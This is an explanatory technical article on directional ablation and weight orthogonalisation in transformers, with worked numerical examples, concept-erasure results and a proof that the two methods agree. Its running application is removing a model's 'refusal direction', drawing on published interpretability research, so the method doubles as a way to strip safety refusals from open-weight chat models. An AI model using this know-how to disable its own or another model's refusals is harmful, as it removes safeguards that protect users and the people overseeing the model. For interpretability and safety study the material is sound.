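# Directional Ablation and Weight Orthogonalisation: Two Ways to Remove a Learned Direction from a Transformer

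## The residual stream and the directions found in it

Directional ablation and weight orthogonalisation are two methods for removing a concept or behaviour from a transformer, the neural network behind present-day language models. Both rest on the finding that a model's internal state, a long list of numbers, often represents a concept along a single direction in the space of such lists. Directional ablation removes that direction from the internal state while the model runs. Weight orthogonalisation edits the model's weights, its stored parameters, so that no part of the model adds anything to the internal state along that direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compare the two methods in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, where they apply them to refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline some requests. The same methods apply to answer length, grammatical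 gender, or any other property that has its own direction.

### Tokens, blocks and the running sum

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A stack of layers, each with two blocks, then updates these vectors. The attention block takes information from the vectors of earlier tokens and adds it to the vector of the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small feed-forward network, computes a nonlinear function of each token's vector separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities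 for the next token.

Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. If x is a token's vector at the start of a layer, the layer computes

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer. (Attention also takes the earlier tokens' vectors as input, which this notation leaves out.) So the vector at any depth is the embedding plus every attention output plus every MLP output up to that point. This running sum is the residual stream. In the field's shorthand, blocks "read" from the stream and "write" to it: a block applies a matrix to the current sum, does its computation, and adds the result back through another matrix.

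Because the stream is a sum, so is any measurement along a fixed direction. Let r be a vector of length one. The component of x along r is the dot product r·x, and

r·x = r·(embedding) + r·(first attention output) + r·(first MLP output) + …

A component of 5 along a direction at layer 20 might be the sum of 1 from the embedding, 6 from an attention block in layer 3 and −2 from an MLP in layer 12. A block's output stays in the stream until another block cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this by writing the negative of what they read.

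The individual entries of the vector have no special significance. Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for concepts in directions rather than in single entries. The stream also has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons that write to it. By Elhage and colleagues' count, a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model about a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions have already written to it. The usual guess is that models use superposition, storing more concepts than there are dimensions along directions that are only nearly perpendicular. If so, deleting one direction also removes a small part of many others.

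### Where normalisation sits

The formulas above omit normalisation, which transformers use to keep the numbers in their vectors in a workable range. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, a common substitute, only divides by the root mean square. Both then usually multiply each entry by a learned scale.

The original transformer normalised the stream itself, after each addition: Norm(x + Block(x)). *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives as the current standard a design that normalises only the copy each block reads:

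x + Block(Norm(x))

with one more normalisation after the last layer. Here the stream remains a plain sum. But a block no longer reads the component along r at its raw size. It reads that component relative to the size of the whole vector, so a component of 5 counts for less in a late layer, where the stream has grown, than in an early one.

Some models also normalise what a block writes:

x + Norm(Block(Norm(x)))

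Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) named this variant in *Peri-LN* and list Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 as models that use it; *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) adds Gemma 3. In training runs of up to 3.2 billion parameters, Kim and colleagues found that the stream's variance grows roughly linearly with depth under this variant, and much faster under the common design. The stream is still a sum. The difference that matters for removing directions is that a normalisation with its own learned scale now sits between a block's output matrix and the stream.

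### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction. It grew out of the observation that, in word vectors, king minus queen roughly equals man minus woman, as if one "gender" vector separated both pairs. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) splits the modern hypothesis into two claims: that every representation in a language model lies along a line, and that the model's state is a sum of a few such representations at a time.

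*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because one confirmed direction satisfies it however many other candidates fail. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction has definite content only if it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset.

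In a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, linear probes (classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations) distinguished black discs from white with an accuracy of only 62–75%. The same kind of probe reached 99% when distinguishing the current player's discs from the opponent's, so the model did represent the discs linearly, but by whose they were rather than by colour. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found linear representations for relations that occur often in text, such as country and capital, but none for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

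The best-known exception is the days of the week. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the seven days in order around a circle, and their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that the models use the circle to answer questions such as "what day is two days after Monday?". Because a circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, deleting one direction would scramble the concept and leave part of it behind. For example, if the days were equally spaced, deleting the direction in that plane at right angles to Monday's would make Tuesday coincide with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday and Thursday with Friday.

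Engels and colleagues saw "early" and "late" times of day shift a weekday's position towards its neighbours, and suggested that the circle might track time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, against 44 to 60 degrees between adjacent days, and phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Pushing the weekday's activation halfway towards the next day moved the hour the model predicted for a train's departure by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size outside the plane of the circle, along the difference between "late" and "early" prompts, moved it by one to two hours. Their evidence suggests that the weekdays behave like seven separate states, still arranged in a circle, and that time of day looks much like an ordinary direction, almost perpendicular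 to the weekday plane. They caution that part of the evidence for separate states rests on a measure of sensitivity whose meaning is still unsettled.

The experiment also tests whether the model uses a property that can be read from its activations. A property can be readable there even if the model doesn't use it, and distinguishing the two cases requires an intervention.

### Finding a direction by difference in means

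Researchers usually find a direction by running the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest. They record the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, average within each set, and subtract one average from the other. Dividing the difference by its length gives r.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) computes a direction for brevity from two sets of prompts, one that asked for a very brief answer and another that drew out long ones. In an example with invented numbers, each set has two prompts and the stream has three dimensions. The brief prompts give activations (4, 1, 5) and (6, 3, 7), with mean (5, 2, 6). The long prompts give (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 3), with mean (2, 2, 2). The difference between the means is (3, 0, 4), which has length √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5, so the unit vector is r = (0.6, 0, 0.8).

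| Prompt | Activation | Component along r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brief, first | (4, 1, 5) | 6.4 |
| Brief, second | (6, 3, 7) | 9.2 |
| Long, first | (1, 3, 1) | 1.4 |
| Long, second | (3, 1, 3) | 4.2 |

The second entry varies from prompt to prompt but has the same average in both sets, so the difference between the means is zero in that entry. The two groups separate cleanly along r, with average components of 7.8 and 2.8. Zero is below the component for all four prompts, so setting the component to zero would move even the long-answer activations outside the range seen in these prompts. Scaling to length one discards the distance of 5 between the two means. Directional ablation does not use this distance, but activation addition, which adds a fixed vector to the stream, does.

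The method also works for other two-way contrasts. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses it to contrast valid with invalid arguments, and plausible with implausible ones. The paper sorts prompts by the label the model predicted rather than the correct one, because the aim was to capture the model's own judgement.

The method's weak point is the choice of prompts, because anything that differs on average between the two sets ends up in r. If every brief prompt carries an extra sentence of instruction and no long prompt does, r will partly represent the presence of that sentence. Matched prompts help, because whatever they share cancels out. Gupta and colleagues found that in ordinary web text, activations for the same weekday scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius. The scatter fell to 0.23 once they had swapped all seven days into each passage and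 subtracted the passage's average. Even with careful prompts, the label on a direction is a guess. Arditi and colleagues concede that their "refusal direction" might represent harm or danger, or no concept with a simple name.

Each layer also yields a candidate direction, and trying several token positions yields more. Glass and colleagues read the last token of the user's message and use heuristics to choose the layer. Arditi and colleagues search over both layers and positions, and select a direction by its effect on held-out prompts. Two teams studying the same behaviour in the same model can therefore end up with different vectors.

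### From word embeddings to running models

Researchers were deleting directions well before chat models existed. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, worked with word embeddings trained on Google News, which represent each word as a fixed vector of 300 numbers. The vector arithmetic that relates *king* to *queen* also related *computer programmer* to *homemaker*. The researchers identified a gender direction from pairs such as *she* and *he*. They then set the component along that direction to zero for neutral words like *nurse*, while keeping it for words like *father*, which are gendered by definition.

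Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, objected that a few hand-picked directions miss most of the information. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction the classifier relies on, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats. After 35 rounds on a different set of word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, about chance, but a small nonlinear network still recovered gender 85% of the time. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, showed that one projection based on the class means prevents linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as those 35 rounds do, and disturbs the remaining space less.

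Arditi and colleagues applied the single projection to running models, specifically 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They wanted to stop a behaviour, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues wanted to prevent any linear classifier from recovering the attribute. Removing one direction can be enough to stop a behaviour even when plenty of information about the concept survives elsewhere, so the result does not contradict the finding that gender occupies dozens of directions or more. In a running model, unlike in fixed word vectors, later blocks can write a deleted direction again. Arditi and colleagues addressed this either by deleting the direction at every layer and token or by editing every matrix that writes to the stream.

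### Measures of what else changes

Removing a direction can also damage abilities unrelated to the concept. Two measures of this damage use the model's token probabilities directly. Cross-entropy loss takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over a text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39, so lower is better. KL divergence measures how far a probability distribution q is from another distribution p, as the sum of p·log(p/q) over all possible tokens. With the original model as p and the edited one as q, it is zero when both models give the same probabilities, and a shift from 80/20 to 60/40 between two tokens gives about 0.09.

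The other measures are benchmarks, which researchers run before and after the edit to compare the scores:

- MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from school to professional level.
- ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (no relation to the ARC-AGI puzzles), consists of multiple-choice science questions from school exams.
- GSM8K contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems in arithmetic that take several steps to solve.
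- TruthfulQA asks questions that invite a popular misconception and scores whether the model avoids repeating it.

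## Projecting a direction out of the activations

Directional ablation measures an activation's component along r and subtracts that multiple of r:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

If r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one, and x = (1, 2, 3), the component of x along r is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 3 = 2.2. Multiplying r by 2.2 gives (1.32, 1.76, 0), and subtracting this from x leaves (−0.32, 0.24, 3). The component along r is now 0.6 × (−0.32) + 0.8 × 0.24 + 0 × 3 = 0. The third entry stays at 3 because the third entry of r is zero. In a real model, r usually has non-zero values in nearly every entry, so the operation changes nearly every number in the vector slightly.

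### The algebra of the projector

The same operation can be written as multiplying by the projector P = I − rrᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and rrᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the ith and jth entries of r. For the r above, the rows of P are (0.64, −0.48, 0), (−0.48, 0.36, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

P is symmetric, because the product of entries i and j is the same in either order. Applying P a second time changes nothing more:

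P² = I − 2rrᵀ + r(rᵀr)rᵀ = I − rrᵀ = P

The last step uses rᵀr = 1, so r must have length one. If r had length two, the formula would subtract four times the component along r, leaving −3 times the original component. If x has no component along r, then r·x = 0, so x′ = x.

A symmetric matrix P with P² = P is an orthogonal projection. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) points out that such a projection maps each vector to the closest vector in the subspace it projects onto. Directional ablation is therefore the smallest change to a single activation that sets its component along r to zero.

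Unlike full removal, partial removal has a further effect each time it is repeated. With strength a, the formula becomes x − a·r(r·x), which leaves a fraction 1 − a of the component along r. Applying it twice leaves (1 − a)², so two half-strength removals take out three quarters of the component.

Removing the component also shortens the vector, in the example from √14 ≈ 3.74 to √9.16 ≈ 3.03. If the next block applies RMSNorm to its input, it divides by the vector's overall size, so the untouched third entry ends up about 24% larger than it would without the projection. This side effect is smaller when the component along r is a small part of the vector.

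### Every layer and every token

Arditi and colleagues apply the projection twice per layer, once before the attention block and once between attention and the MLP. They apply it at every token position. If an earlier token kept its component along the direction, attention could copy that component to later tokens.

A single projection is not enough because later blocks can write along r again. Suppose, as before, that the component along r at layer 20 is 5, the sum of 1 from the embedding, 6 from attention in layer 3 and −2 from the MLP in layer 12. Projecting once, just after layer 3, sets the component to zero at that point. If the MLP in layer 12 still writes −2, the component at layer 20 is −2. The MLP may instead write a different value, since its input has changed.

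*Amnesic Probing* (2020) measured this kind of recovery in the language model BERT. The experiment removed linear information about part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from one layer, then trained new probes on the layers after it. When the edited layer was one of the first seven, the later probes were only 5.72 to 12.69 percentage points less accurate than probes on the unedited model. The rest of the stream still held enough information about the words for later layers to recover their part of speech.

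In *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) intervene at only one layer, near the middle of the network. They edit the stream at every token there, so no signal from earlier layers can bypass the edit, but later layers can still compute it again. The method is also sensitive to the choice of layer. They found that a poor choice either had no effect or made the model produce nonsense.

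One weakness of projecting r out at every layer is that r comes from a single layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took a direction from layer 40 and projected it out at all 80 layers to test whether the model would still produce responses the paper calls derails. This removed most derails, though 9 survived in one run and 5 in another. Removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 out of 50 completions in one run and 44 in the other, but preserved the behaviour. Some derails may have survived the removal of the fitted direction because the concept lies along a somewhat different direction in other layers. The alternative is to fit a separate projection for each layer, as *LEACE* (2023) does. The projections must be fitted in order from the first layer, because each removal changes the activations that reach the next one.

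### Several directions at once

Subtracting the component along each of several directions removes them all if the directions are perpendicular, but not if they overlap. For example, take r₁ = (1, 0, 0), r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the same x = (1, 2, 3). The components of x along r₁ and r₂ are 1 and 2.2. Subtracting both multiples from x gives (−1.32, 0.24, 3), which still has components of −1.32 along r₁ and −0.6 along r₂, because the calculation subtracts the part the two directions share twice.

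Removing the directions one after the other doesn't work either. Removing r₁ gives (0, 2, 3), and removing r₂ from that gives (−0.96, 0.72, 3). The component along r₂ is now zero, but the second step has changed the component along r₁ from 0 to −0.96.

The remedy is an orthonormal basis, a set of mutually perpendicular vectors of length one that span the same space as the original directions. Subtracting from r₂ its component along r₁ leaves (0, 0.8, 0), which scales to (0, 1, 0). Removing the components of x along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) gives (0, 0, 3), which has no component along r₁ or r₂. In general, if the columns of a matrix Q form such a basis, the projector is P = I − QQᵀ.

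Iterative nullspace projection avoids the overlap because each new direction it finds is perpendicular to the earlier ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the product of the successive projectors is therefore also a projector, which isn't true of every product of projectors. They recompute the projector from the full set of directions at every round because rounding errors build up in a long product.

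*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) notes that the stream loses one dimension for each perpendicular direction removed. In the *LEACE* experiments, 20 rounds of the iterative method on 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT deleted 360 of the model's 768 dimensions, and a probe still did better than guessing the most common tag. After such a large deletion, a change in behaviour is only weak evidence about part of speech in particular. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the amnesic experiments with methods that remove only the differences between class means. Those methods passed control tests in two settings where the iterative method did not.

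Researchers do not yet know how many directions a behaviour needs. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), which is about erasing factual knowledge, extends directional ablation from one direction to a set of concept-specific directions in each layer. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) looks for multidimensional representations of whether a statement is true. A cone is the set of all weighted sums of a few directions in which no weight is negative. The paper describes a gradient-based search for such directions. Unlike difference in means, which only averages activations, the search optimises a vector for its effect on behaviour when it is added or ablated.

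A behaviour can survive the removal of one direction even if the model uses only that one, because the estimate of r may be off. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, the directions fitted on two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 would mean identical, 0 perpendicular). Projecting out one of them would leave 57% of the other's length, since √(1 − 0.82²) ≈ 0.57. An error of that size could explain some of the surviving derails even if a single direction caused them all.

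### Comparison with activation addition

Activation addition adds a fixed vector to every activation, or subtracts one. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, treat such additive edits as the general form of steering, the practice of changing a model's behaviour through its activations while it runs. The difference from ablation is easiest to see in the invented brevity example from earlier, where the mean activations of the brief and long prompts were 5 apart along r:

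| Prompt | Component along r | After subtracting 5r | After directional ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief, first | 6.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Brief, second | 9.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Long, first | 1.4 | −3.6 | 0 |
| Long, second | 4.2 | −0.8 | 0 |

Subtracting 5r moves the two brief prompts exactly to where the long ones started. It also lowers the long prompts by 5, below any value in the original data. Ablation moves each prompt by a different amount, and all four end at the same value.

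Addition therefore erases no information. The distance between any two activations does not change, a linear probe needs only a shifted threshold, and adding 5r back restores the original. Ablation discards the component along r, and no later step can recover it from x′ alone. But addition can produce a behaviour that was absent, which ablation cannot do.

Arditi and colleagues add their vector at only one layer, and it then stays in the residual stream like any block's output. Ablation, by contrast, has to be repeated after every block that might write along r.

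Marshall and colleagues criticise both operations. Addition applies the same push regardless of how much of the behaviour an activation already contains, so the results vary between prompts. Ablation uses zero to represent the absence of the behaviour, although typical activations are often far from zero and some of the behaviour is usually present. Affine ablation would instead set the component to a reference value, such as 2.8, the average for the long prompts in the brevity example.

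### Whether the concept is gone

Saying that a model no longer has a concept after directional ablation could mean that the activations have no component along r, that no linear probe can recover the concept from them, or that the model can't use the concept. The formula guarantees only the first.

Projecting out a direction can leave the information it carried recoverable, and the simplest reason is that other directions are correlated with it. Suppose each word had two numbers, one for gender and one for how closely the word relates to caring work: *nurse* (−0.5, 0.9), *receptionist* (−0.4, 0.6), *captain* (0.5, 0.1) and *engineer* (0.4, 0.2). Deleting the first number leaves 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2. A threshold at 0.4 still separates the words whose gender values were negative from those whose values were positive.

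*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) found that gender information remained in the word embeddings from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender association and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the original association for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the removal. *Nurse* was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words than to explicitly masculine ones, but it was still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. The boundary between two clusters of this kind is flat, so a linear probe could have separated the words as well as the algorithm did.

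The choice of directions matters as well as their number. A linear classifier still predicted gender with 80.7% accuracy after Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten hand-picked gender directions, but with 54.4% accuracy after they removed ten directions learned from data.

A direction found by difference in means gives a stronger result. The two class means differ only by a multiple of r, so projecting r out makes them equal. *LEACE* proves that equal class means are exactly the condition under which no linear probe trained with a convex loss (one whose graph curves upwards, as the standard losses for linear probes do) can beat a constant guess. A linear probe's average score for a class is its score at the class mean, so equal means give both classes the same average score. With a convex loss, spread around that average cannot lower the loss. The LEACE eraser also makes the means equal, but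 with a smaller average change to the data than this projection.

Equal means still leave room for nonlinear encoding, as the brevity example shows. Projecting r = (0.6, 0, 0.8) out of its four activations gives:

| Prompt | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brief, first | (4, 1, 5) | (0.16, 1, −0.12) |
| Brief, second | (6, 3, 7) | (0.48, 3, −0.36) |
| Long, first | (1, 3, 1) | (0.16, 3, −0.12) |
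| Long, second | (3, 1, 3) | (0.48, 1, −0.36) |

Both pairs now average (0.32, 2, −0.24), so logistic regression learns nothing from them. But a simple rule still separates them perfectly: the prompt is brief if its first two entries are both low or both high, and long if one is low and the other high. (A flat boundary placed by hand can even get three of the four right. The theorem concerns the loss of a probe, not the accuracy of every possible threshold.)

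How much nonlinear information can be recovered after a projection depends on the classifier used. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) observes that linear projections often seem to work well even against nonlinear predictors. Gonen and Goldberg had recovered gender with 88.88% accuracy using a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel. The same kind of classifier did no better than chance after Ravfogel and colleagues' 35 rounds of nullspace projection, although their small neural network had recovered gender. A failed attack therefore rules out only attacks of the same type. *LEACE* conjectures that no edit can block every nonlinear attack without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

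The guarantee also applies to the whole population and can fail within a subgroup. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for maths prompts and 0 for history prompts, and the second is 1 for brief prompts and 0 for long ones. If 80% of the brief prompts and 20% of the long ones are about maths, the class means for brief and long differ by (0.6, 1). Projecting that direction out leaves one informative quantity, the first entry minus 0.6 times the second, which averages 0.2 for both brief and long prompts. However, it is 0.4 for brief maths prompts and 1 for long ones, and −0.6 for brief history prompts and 0 for long ones, so anyone who knows the topic can still tell brief prompts from long ones without error.

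He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If two yes-or-no labels are associated, an edit that hides the first from linear probes, both overall and among examples with the same value of the second, must also destroy the linear signal for the second. They tested LEACE on embeddings from four image models, using 85 pairs of celebrity-face attributes. In all four models, information about the erased attribute survived among faces with the same value of the other attribute. On chest X-rays, they could still detect which patients with the same diagnosis had a chest tube.

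In a language model, the theorem is also limited to the layer and token position where researchers computed the means, and to the prompts they used. At another layer, the two classes may differ along another direction, and projecting out the original r would leave that difference in place.

The model may still be able to use the concept after the projection, because its later blocks are nonlinear. An MLP could apply a rule like the one for the four brevity prompts and write the answer along a direction other than r. Only testing the model's behaviour can show whether it still uses the concept. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that projecting out a concept direction reduced the separation between activations with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, while projecting out random directions reduced it by no more than chance. This is good evidence that the directions were specific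 to their concepts, but the result measures the activations, not what the model does with them.

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) measured how projecting out a direction affects a model's answers. The experiment copied part of the residual stream from one run into another, which led the model to answer as if a hidden variable, in this case a language, had the value from the first run. Projecting that language's direction out of the copied activations removed between 19% and 46% of these switched answers, depending on the language pair and the layer. The directions for the 20 languages overlapped heavily, with an average cosine of 0.50, so removing one also removed part of the others, but the effect persisted after a correction for this overlap. At least half of the switched answers survived the removal, carried by something else in the stream that the experiment did not identify. The paper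 therefore describes the behaviour as running "through" the direction and does not claim that the hidden variable mediates it.

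## Orthogonalising the weights, and the proof that the two methods agree

Directional ablation has to run alongside the model and subtract the component along r again after each block. Weight orthogonalisation does the subtraction once, in the stored matrices, and the model then runs as usual. A writer W takes an input t, such as the hidden values inside an MLP, and adds Wt to the residual stream. The edit replaces W with

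W′ = PW = W − r(rᵀW)

The product Wt is a sum of the columns of W, weighted by the entries of t. Multiplying W by P removes the component along r from every column, so the edited matrix's output, a weighted sum of these new columns, has no component along r for any t.

For example, take r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) again and a writer with two inputs, so that W has two columns:

| Column of W | Component along r | Part removed | Column of PW |
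| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.6 | (0.36, 0.48, 0) | (0.64, −0.48, 1) |
| (1, −1, 0) | −0.2 | (−0.12, −0.16, 0) | (1.12, −0.84, 0) |

For the input t = (1, 1), the original matrix W outputs the sum of its columns, (2, −1, 1), which has a component of 0.4 along r. The edited matrix PW outputs (1.76, −1.32, 1), which has no component along r. Projecting the original output gives the same vector, because P(Wt) = (PW)t.

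The effect of the edit depends on which side of W the projector multiplies. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) studies W(I − uuᵀ), where u is a unit vector in the space of the writer's inputs. That edit removes the effect of the input's component along u, but the writer's output can still have a component along r. In the example, u = (1, 0) would delete the first column's contribution and leave (1, −1, 0), whose component along r is −0.2.

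### Which parts of the model are writers

Arditi and colleagues list the token embedding matrix, the positional embedding matrix, the attention output matrices, the MLP output matrices and any output biases. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) lists the same four kinds of matrix. The query, key and value matrices, the MLP's input matrix and the unembedding only read from the stream, so the edit does not change them.

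The list depends on the architecture. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so the matrix that holds those vectors also writes to the residual stream. Llama models encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention block, which adds nothing to the stream. Glass and colleagues name only the token embedding, attention output and MLP output matrices. That list is complete for models with no output biases and no learned positional embeddings, such as the Llama, Qwen3 and SOLAR models they edited.

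An output bias b is a constant vector that a block adds at every token. The edit replaces it with Pb. Biases inside the attention block need no separate treatment. Attention averages the tokens' value vectors with weights that sum to one, so a bias on the values passes through the average unchanged. The attention output matrix then maps it to a constant vector. *BEFT* (2025) derives this equivalence between a value bias and an output bias. Because the output matrix produces this constant, orthogonalising the matrix also removes the constant's component along r. The Qwen2.5 models, for example, have biases only on the queries, keys and values, according to *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026).

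A mixture-of-experts model has many more matrices that write to the residual stream. It replaces the single MLP in a layer with several, called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. The layer adds a weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs to the stream. Since the router can pick any expert, every expert's output matrix counts, and a model with 24 layers and 32 experts per layer has 768 of them. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi orthogonalised each expert's output matrix separately, using the same direction for all of them. The weights the router gives the experts don't affect the argument, because the projection of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the projections.

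### A rank-one change

The edit subtracts r(rᵀW), a column vector times a row vector. This matrix has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector, here r. In the example, the two removed parts are 0.6r and −0.2r.

PW has the same shape as W, so the edited model takes up exactly as much storage as the original. The difference between the two matrices, r(rᵀW), takes much less. An attention output matrix in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries, but storing the change requires only the 4,096 numbers in rᵀW, plus one copy of r for the whole model. Adding r(rᵀW) back to PW restores W. The edited matrix alone isn't enough to recover the original, because rᵀPW is zero whatever rᵀW was.

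The order of multiplication affects how long the edit takes. Computing rrᵀ first and multiplying it by W takes about 69 billion multiplications for a matrix of this size, while computing the row rᵀW first and then multiplying r by it takes about 34 million. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) uses the same reordering for edits of higher rank.

The weight-edited model does the same operations as the original and runs at the same speed. Directional ablation adds about 8,200 multiplications per token for each projection, or 0.05% of what one attention output matrix needs. This extra arithmetic is negligible, but the software has to intercept the activations while the model runs. Zhu and Khalili point out that a model with the edit folded into its weights needs no such code and works with existing software for serving and compressing models. However, an operator can switch directional ablation off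 for a single request, whereas a weight edit stays until someone reverses it.

### The proof

Number the writes that follow the embedding 1, 2, 3 and so on, with two per layer. Let x_k be a token's stream after write k, W_k the writer, and t_k the writer's input. The two methods compute:

Directional ablation: x_k = P(x_{k−1} + W_k t_k)

Weight orthogonalisation: x_k = x_{k−1} + PW_k t_k

The claim is that after every write, both runs have the same stream at every token, and that this stream has no component along r.

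The two methods agree at the start because directional ablation projects a token's embedding e to Pe, and the orthogonalised model already stores Pe as the embedding. If there is a positional embedding p, they still agree because P(e + p) = Pe + Pp.

Now suppose the claim holds after write k − 1. The next block receives the same streams in both runs. The edit has not touched the parts of the block that read them, so both runs compute the same t_k. This is why the claim has to cover every token: an attention block also reads the streams of earlier tokens. It follows that

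P(x_{k−1} + W_k t_k) = Px_{k−1} + PW_k t_k = x_{k−1} + PW_k t_k

The first step works because P is linear, and the second because x_{k−1} has no component along r, so P leaves it unchanged. The left side is the stream under directional ablation, and the right side is the stream in the orthogonalised model. Neither term on the right has a component along r, so the claim also holds after write k. An output bias adds Pb_k to both sides.

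After the last write, both runs therefore pass the same vector to the unembedding and give the same probabilities for the next token. If they choose the same token, the argument applies again to the longer text, and so on to the end of the response.

Arditi and colleagues prove the step for a single write, assuming that directional ablation was applied after every earlier write. The induction justifies this assumption and also establishes that t_k is the same in both runs.

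With the embedding (1, 2, 3) and the write (2, −1, 1) from the example, the two methods reach the same stream as follows:

| Stage | Directional ablation | Weight orthogonalisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | (1, 2, 3) | (−0.32, 0.24, 3) |
| After projection | (−0.32, 0.24, 3) | no projection needed |
| Write | (2, −1, 1) | (1.76, −1.32, 1) |
| Sum | (1.68, −0.76, 4) | (1.44, −1.08, 4) |
| After projection | (1.44, −1.08, 4) | no projection needed |

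The result depends on the stream having no component along r before the write. If the orthogonalised model had kept its original embedding, the sum would be (2.76, 0.68, 4), which still has the embedding's component of 2.2. Directional ablation would remove that component after the write, but orthogonalising a writer's weights changes only what that writer adds. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) makes the general point with an MLP whose output matrix is zero. An edit that depends only on that MLP's output can only add a constant, while an edit to the stream after the addition can depend on everything the stream contains.

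The proof holds for nonlinear blocks because all of a block's nonlinear computation goes into producing t_k, and both runs compute t_k from the same input. Normalisation can introduce a component along r that the stream lacks, because it multiplies the entries by different learned scales. For example, ignoring the division by the vector's size, scales of (2, 1, 1) would turn (−0.32, 0.24, 3) into (−0.64, 0.24, 3), which has a component of about −0.19 along r. This component is the same in both runs, so they still agree.

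The proof also doesn't imply that t_k is the same as in the original model, because removing r early on can change what every later block computes. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* distinguishes the change in what an edited component writes, which is exact, from the further assumption that the other components go on writing what they did before. The two methods agree without this assumption, since any later changes are the same in both runs.

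### The premises

The proof relies on six premises, and real models and experiments do not always satisfy them:

1. **One fixed r.** Both methods use the same direction at every layer and token. Otherwise, P at one write could change a stream that an earlier write had left free of a different direction.
2. **Full strength.** The strength a is 1. At lower strengths, some of the component stays in the stream, and directional ablation shrinks it again after each write while the weight edit doesn't.
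3. **Every writer covered.** The weight edit reaches every matrix and bias that adds to the stream, and directional ablation follows every one of those additions at every token.
4. **Outputs added without further transformation.** PW guarantees that Wt has no component along r, but a normalisation between the writer and the stream could put one back.
5. **No edited matrix used for anything else.** Some models also use their token embedding matrix as the unembedding, so editing it changes a part that reads from the stream.
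6. **Exact arithmetic.** Computers round, and the two methods round at different points.

### The last layer's output

The third premise raises a question about the published definition of directional ablation. A model with 32 layers has 65 states of the stream, one after the embedding and two more for each layer. Arditi and colleagues project the stream twice per layer, before attention and before the MLP, which covers 64 of these states. The remaining state is the one after the last MLP, which the unembedding reads.

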